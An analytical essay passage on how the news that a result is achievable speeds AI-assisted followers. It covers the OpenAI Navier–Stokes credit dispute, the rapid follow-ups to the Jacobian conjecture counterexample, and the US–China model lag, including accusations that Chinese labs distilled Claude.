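If OpenAI also learned something about Buckmaster and Alpöge's method, the case is weaker evidence of how much it helps to know only that a result is achievable. They published their results shortly before midnight on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. In an accompanying statement, Buckmaster wrote that OpenAI had taken the same route he and Alpöge had quietly chosen, and had sent its first prompt only after word of their work reached the company. OpenAI's own dates are consistent with his claim about the timing.

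Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. In the passage Willison quotes, Buckmaster says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, and that he got no answer when he asked again about training. He adds that he does not know whether OpenAI used their data and is not accusing anyone.

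OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before the pair released it, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it says that, "while unlikely", it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Buckmaster then pointed out that the new model's training began after he and Alpöge found their result. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, thought it unfair to suggest that OpenAI had trained on the pair's inputs, but he said its agents had followed a path based partly on rumours of a strategy.

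The proofs don't settle the matter. Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Bubeck said OpenAI's model had solved Euler by totally different means, but that its Navier–Stokes proof does use a method similar to the pair's. After a first look, Alpöge thought the Navier–Stokes proof was closer to another, unpublished Euler proof by him and Buckmaster.

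A published source could explain the resemblance. Both teams relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who by 2023 had proved blowup for the Euler equations with a rough external force. Their technique combines infinitely many smooth solutions, or layers, into one that blows up. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force may not be smooth, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. Both AI-assisted teams found ways around this obstacle. OpenAI's agents could presumably read the earlier papers in their copy of the internet, and versions C and D of the prize problem explicitly allow a force. OpenAI was therefore a follower with most of a method already in print, whether or not it learned anything from Codex.

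The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI handled credit. Buckmaster says that Bubeck wanted Alpöge's name left off because he works for Anthropic, and that when Buckmaster threatened to go public, somebody on the call asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck called the allegations false and inflammatory, but he apologised for that question as an "extremely poor choice of words" and said he had meant the opposite. Wright (2026), in *The Fight Over OpenAI's Math Breakthrough*, reports that Bubeck said he could not consider Alpöge an independent academic once he learned that the pair had used Anthropic's models. OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement that would recognise the pair's priority, and it acknowledges that they solved forced Euler first.

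The rumour also led its subjects, Buckmaster and Alpöge, to publish their proofs early instead of writing them up properly as they had planned. Buckmaster apologised for one of the papers, calling it "AI slop".

### Tao's warning

On 8 September Tao, a Fields medallist, wrote that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project has reached its full potential. In the post, which Willison (2026) reproduces, he warned that researchers may stop sharing promising directions, which would reverse centuries of open science and do serious long-term damage to the field.

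The warning also applies to weaker news than a report of success, because a rival only has to hear that a good mathematician considers a problem worth a year's work. Silence may not fully protect a secret either, since Flerov inferred that the American bomb project existed after noticing that papers had stopped appearing.

### Hints about software flaws

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, had reported something similar about security in August. When developers find a flaw in open-source software, they normally discuss a repair for a few days before releasing it. Madhavapeddy saw attempts to exploit one flaw within about ten minutes of its repair being posted for discussion, according to *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026). His own agents could also find the flaw when he told them roughly what it was about. He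 concluded that "just the rumour of a security issue" seems to be enough for attackers (quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier, 2026).

Willison compared this with the Navier–Stokes case on the day of OpenAI's announcement. The comparison holds for speed, but the attackers knew more than that a flaw existed. A proposed repair shows where the flaw is, and even a rough description of the flaw rules out most of the program. Knowing only that a large program has a flaw would hardly help them, because nearly everyone assumes that it has some.

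We also don't know how much the hint helped Madhavapeddy's agents, because agents find many flaws without one. The maintainer of rclone, another open-source project, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026. About three-quarters of the recent reports contained something worth examining.

### Telling a model the answer exists

The disproof of the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026 shows how fast a mathematical result can now spread. The conjecture, from 1939, says that if a map made of polynomials has the same non-zero Jacobian determinant everywhere, another polynomial map reverses it. The determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. Alpöge posted a counterexample in three variables that he had obtained with Claude Fable. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* notes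 that the counterexample was short enough for other mathematicians to verify easily.

*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) records that computer-checked verifications appeared the same day. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) reports that a mathematician named Gallagher had an infinite family of counterexamples a day after the first, and that another, Speyer, had a geometric explanation three days later. Gao then extended the construction to every higher dimension with help from Claude Fable 5. In September, *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) showed how to find one with elementary mathematics and no AI. Van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985.

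These followers had the counterexample itself, not just the news that one exists. Tao's account of the difficulty, reported in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), suggests that the news alone would have left most of the work to do. Three polynomials of degree seven in three variables have 360 coefficients in total, which must satisfy 1,329 equations. Tao thought it very unlikely that anyone could have found the example by brute force.

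A related problem comes closer to testing how much it helps to know that something exists. The Gaussian moments conjecture concerns averages of polynomials in normally distributed random variables. Mathematicians had already proved that it implies the Jacobian conjecture, so once the Jacobian conjecture was disproved, a counterexample to the Gaussian moments conjecture had to exist. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) reports that its author told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether a small counterexample to the Gaussian moments conjecture might therefore exist. The model produced one in four variables with no further human help. After seeing that example, Claude Fable 5 found one in three variables.

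This shows that a public model can act on such news from a single prompt. Measuring how much the news helped would require matching runs without it. If ChatGPT could search the web, it may also have read the Jacobian counterexample and built on it.

Models sometimes reproduce recent results without being told the outcome. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) gave language models conjectures sampled at random from preprints. A surprising number of the conjectures they proved already had proofs, in revised versions of the preprints or in later papers by other people. If the models hadn't seen those proofs, they made the discoveries independently and didn't need a leader's announcement.

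A better experiment would use problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, and tell the model in only half of the runs that a proof exists. Repeating a company's search is harder. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) criticises reports of AI mathematics for often omitting the model's version, the prompts and the software around the model.

### Which AI research works like this

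A follower that uses AI agents to search can act within days on news that a result is achievable. The Navier–Stokes case supports this only for a follower with a very strong model, millions of dollars to spend at once, a published line of attack and a program that can check the answer.

Checking matters because nobody can read the work of 10,000 agents. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) points out that counterexamples suit such searches especially well, since a single one refutes a general claim. But one of the ten AI disproofs it lists reportedly failed because the AI system used an object that the conjecture excluded. Even with Lean, a person has to make sure that the program checked the statement mathematicians wanted to prove.

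Some AI research has the same advantages. Agents can rewrite the code that runs on the chips, confirm that its output hasn't changed and measure whether it is faster. They can also compare prompts, or try different training examples on a model as cheap to train as s1. If a leader announced that it had halved the compute needed for some standard calculation, a rival could have thousands of agents looking for the method the same day.

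A large training run can cost about the same as a search by AI agents but test far fewer ideas. At $2 per chip-hour, 10,000 chips cost $14.4 million for a month, about the same as Willison's estimate for OpenAI's entire effort on all the problems. The training run yields one result at the end of the month, whereas the agents could try thousands of ideas at once and drop the bad ones within hours.

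Small trials can't always replace the large run. Agents that could test ideas only on DeepSeek's smallest models would have rejected the method that later matched o1.

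## What the gap between American and Chinese models shows

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a language model that anyone can download. It came out a week after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and its test scores were close to theirs. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 wrote that the scores, taken at face value, meant China had caught up, but was skeptical of them. The release unsettled financial markets and prompted new threats from the Trump administration, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

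### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one index and uses it to measure how far behind American models Chinese ones are in time. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. In a study reported by NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute compares downloadable Chinese models with earlier American products. Other estimates give the difference in test scores. Bloomberg Intelligence compares scores on LiveBench, a public set of tests, according to ChinaTechNews in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) also gives a percentage. The most recent comparison, *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") by the entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026), uses scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

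| Where the estimate appears | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| NDTV, from the AI Security Institute | 2026 | 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* | June 2026 | 6 per cent, compared with 9 per cent in May |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3 per cent |
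| Ahmed | November 2026 | Up to 9 months |
| Qi, from Artificial Analysis | December 2026 | 28 per cent (a score of 47 against 65) |

The measured gap rose from 3 to 28 per cent in two months largely because the tests became harder. When two models both find most of the questions easy, they get similar scores even if one is much better at the hard ones. At the end of October, Artificial Analysis added real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more private questions to its tests. Qi notes that a Kimi model that had ranked fourth in the world on the old tests did much worse on the new ones. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, now ranks twelfth. Qi thinks the new tests may have exposed a difference that the old ones missed.

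Estimates of the lag in months depend on when it is measured. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's best Qwen3 model of July 2025 scored 145.3, slightly below OpenAI's o3, which had been released 100 days earlier. Three later Chinese models, from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, scored no higher, so at the start of December China's best score was still slightly below that of o3, which was by then seven and a half months old. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already reached 154. The lag shrinks when a Chinese developer releases a good model and then grows until the next one. It also depends on the starting point, as it did for R1 and Gopher. OpenAI announced o3 four months before releasing it, so Qwen3's lag of 100 days becomes seven months if we count from the announcement.

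Kimi K3 scored 158 on the same index and Claude Fable 5 scored 163, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American policy organisation SCSP. A straight line from Gemini 3 Pro's score in November to Fable 5's in June passes 158 in mid-February, about five months before Kimi K3. This estimate is rough because a single score can be off by several points, but it agrees with the AI Security Institute's range. Kimi K3 was a very good model, but it had probably not caught up with the leading American models.

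### What goes into the lag

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. A Chinese developer's lag under these controls doesn't show how quickly it would follow if it could buy any chips it wanted, or how far it would get without a leader to follow.

Without the controls, Chinese developers would have more compute, but probably still less than the Americans. Brookings attributes the Chinese shortage to limited capital as well as to the controls. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone.

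Smugglers also get chips into China despite the controls, and Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries. City Journal, which favours stricter enforcement, reports that the chips seized in a single smuggling case are typically worth more than the responsible agency's annual enforcement budget. It cites two analysts who expect smuggling to become China's main source of AI compute.

In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question* (1 December 2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer propose dividing Chinese capability into two parts. The homegrown part comes from domestic compute, talent and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, spying, people returning from American companies, research help from American models, and training tasks bought from suppliers. They want to know what the gap would be if American companies slowed down, and they single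 out distillation because it may contribute a lot and American companies could do something about it.

Their list omits existence news and published methods. Existence news from an American company is clearly US-derived, but it doesn't fit well with the other items because a company can't withhold it the way it can close a suspicious account. Selling a product reveals what the product can do. The news also affects how developers use their homegrown resources. If Moonshot's own engineers use legally bought chips to build something that OpenAI has already demonstrated, all the resources are homegrown, but Moonshot has avoided the risk of spending them on something impossible. Subtracting every item on the list from Chinese capability would therefore leave more than Chinese developers could have achieved without the American news.

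### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators connected with Alibaba. SCSP, which collected these figures, also repeats a claim that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within a day of the release.

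On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of extracting "capabilities worth billions" since 2024 by buying subscriptions in bulk and training on the outputs. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the agencies said this had let DeepSeek understate its training costs. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

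Even if every figure is right, it is hard to say how much the Chinese models gained. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, and that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. MiniMax's total works out to about 7,700 tokens for each of its 13 million exchanges. At that rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to only 1.2 billion tokens, and Alibaba's to more than 220 billion.

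The AI Security Institute chose DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 as its two examples of Chinese models that were only four to seven months behind. If Claude's outputs were the main reason for Chinese progress, DeepSeek should have fallen well behind Alibaba and MiniMax. Zhipu is not among the four companies in SCSP's count. These examples are only weak evidence against distillation as the main explanation, because Anthropic's figures are minimums for different periods and the companies may have used other American models. SCSP, whose report is about the threat from distillation, accepts that test scores can't be used to separate Chinese engineering from copied ability.

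Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar ability with several times less compute, and that the saving is much larger on narrow skills. It also warns that developers may tune distilled models to particular tests. That would make the models look better on LiveBench than on the private questions Artificial Analysis added in October.

### What existence news cannot supply

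Capabilities spread to poorer developers while the richest stay ahead. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) attribute both to the falling cost of training. An image classifier with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because chips became cheaper and methods improved. Falling costs let more developers afford a given capability, which the paper calls the access effect. They also let each developer train a better model on the same budget, which the paper calls the performance effect. The developer with the largest budget therefore tends to reach each new capability first.

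We can use their figures to work out how long a follower with less compute should take. Better methods halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months, and the compute used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months. If a follower benefits from the better methods and its compute grows as fast as the leader's, its effective compute doubles every 3.6 months.

| The leader's compute as a multiple of the follower's | Lag if the follower's compute doubles every six months | Lag if the follower's compute stops growing |
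|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 6.5 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 30 months |

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates the multiple of 3.5 for a leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart. The ratio is larger for smaller Chinese companies. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

A lag of six or seven months is thus about what we should expect from an ordinary difference in compute. The agreement between the expected and actual lag could be luck, since methods for language models may have improved at a different rate from those for image recognition. But if the estimate is roughly right, we don't need a Chinese breakthrough or large-scale theft to explain how quickly Chinese models match American ones.

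The calculation assumes that the follower gets each better method as soon as the leader does. Papers, hiring and news that a capability is achievable help make that roughly true, and without them the lag would be longer. But none of them supplies chips, so no amount of such news would prevent the lag in the right-hand column from more than doubling.

Followers still have to search for methods that work. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, even though they can read the literature and see what American products do. Even a follower that learned every method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run.

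R1 matched o1's first published results in about four months, rather than the twelve expected from the table, even though Epoch AI's rough guess is that DeepSeek used a tenth of the compute that had gone into o1. Training models to reason was new and still took little compute, so knowing what to try helped more than it usually does.

### Two readings of the same facts

After R1, and again after Kimi K3, some people concluded that the export controls were failing or had even backfired. Brendan Burke, a chip analyst at Futurum Group, gives them some support. He told Osmonbekov that Chinese laboratories found a much more efficient way to compute attention, one of the most computationally demanding parts of a language model, because they had less compute.

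Dario Amodei of Anthropic disagreed in a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and the export controls. He argued that the cost of any given ability was falling steeply anyway, so a Chinese model some months behind the American ones should also be cheaper. He thought several companies could match o1 for the moment because nobody had yet spent much on the kind of training it used, and that chips would matter more once companies did.

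Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on compute efficiency, argued in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) that export controls can slow a whole industry more easily than they can stop a single training run, because the industry also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers. He also criticised American officials for taking months to close loopholes, so R1 shows what a Chinese company could do under porous controls.

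This second view has since become more common and more heated. Fedasiuk (2026) titled an article about Kimi K3 *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028, and in the bad one China catches up with the help of American compute. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

No Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index since 2023, which would be odd if compute hardly mattered, as the strongest version of the first view implies. Chinese developers don't believe this version either. Yao and Lin both complained about chips at the Beijing summit, and Epoch AI quotes Zhipu's Tang Jie as saying that the gap may be widening. But a more modest version of the view still holds, that the controls have not prevented China from staying within months of the leader.

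The second view explains why Chinese developers are close but still behind, but it can explain almost any gap, because its supporters can attribute a small one to following and a large one to the controls. It does predict that Chinese developers will seldom lead in anything, and there is some evidence against this. GLM-5.2 topped LiveBench's agentic coding ranking in June, and Qi considers ByteDance's Seedance one of the world's leading video-generation models.

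Neither view follows from the lag alone. To know whether the controls have worked, we would need to know how large the gap would be without them. If Chinese compute grows as fast as American compute, the lag in the table stays constant for years. Controls that slowed that growth would lengthen the lag only gradually.

### Learning from China

American developers learn from Chinese demonstrations too. Qi writes that DeepSeek made the whole industry realise that a very good model need not be expensive to run, and that some OpenAI and Google models now compete on cost as well as ability. DeepSeek showed that a low running cost was achievable, but it also published how it had achieved it, so, as in most of the earlier cases, we can't say how much the news alone contributed. It is also hard to check how much the Americans copied, because Chinese developers describe their methods in papers but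 American companies rarely say which of those methods they have adopted.

Epoch AI argues that American and Chinese labs can copy each other, so copying does little to close a tenfold gap in compute. If DeepSeek publishes a method that halves the cost of training, OpenAI can halve its costs too. OpenAI may gain more, because some improvements work better at larger scale. In Pilz and colleagues' terms, a Chinese discovery has its greatest performance effect in the United States.

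### If the leader slowed down or stopped announcing

Suppose American companies slowed to half speed but kept selling their best models. On either view, Chinese developers would close a six-month gap, in about a year if they kept up their own pace. If matching American models shows independent ability, they should then overtake the Americans without slowing down. If it mostly shows that following takes fewer resources than leading, they should slow down near the frontier, where they would have no stronger model to distil and would have to run more of the failed experiments themselves.

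Parrack thinks an American laboratory could work at roughly half speed and still keep pace with its Chinese counterpart. He estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast when two laboratories have equally good models. He adds that the American lead matters little if others can distil or steal the models overnight.

If American companies instead kept developing models but stopped announcing results and selling their best ones, Chinese progress should hardly change on the first view but slow on the second, partly because distillation would stop and partly because Chinese developers would no longer know which expensive experiments were worth paying for. Outsiders would struggle to tell which view was right, since they couldn't compare Chinese models with American ones they had never seen. Every leading company would also have to take part. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning,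 for example, but followers could soon train on reasoning from Google's models.

The autumn of 2026 offers a partial test. American companies made distillation harder but announced their new models as prominently as ever, so developers elsewhere could still learn what was achievable. If the gap really widened, Chinese developers had probably relied on American outputs for something that this knowledge couldn't replace.

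But other things changed at the same time. Artificial Analysis made its tests harder, and the United States tightened access to chips abroad. American companies also began to get more help from their own models. According to Qi, the evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, probably in large part because Anthropic used AI in its research. At that rate, a seven-month lag represents nearly twice as much progress as it used to, and the gap would widen even if Chinese developers had lost nothing.
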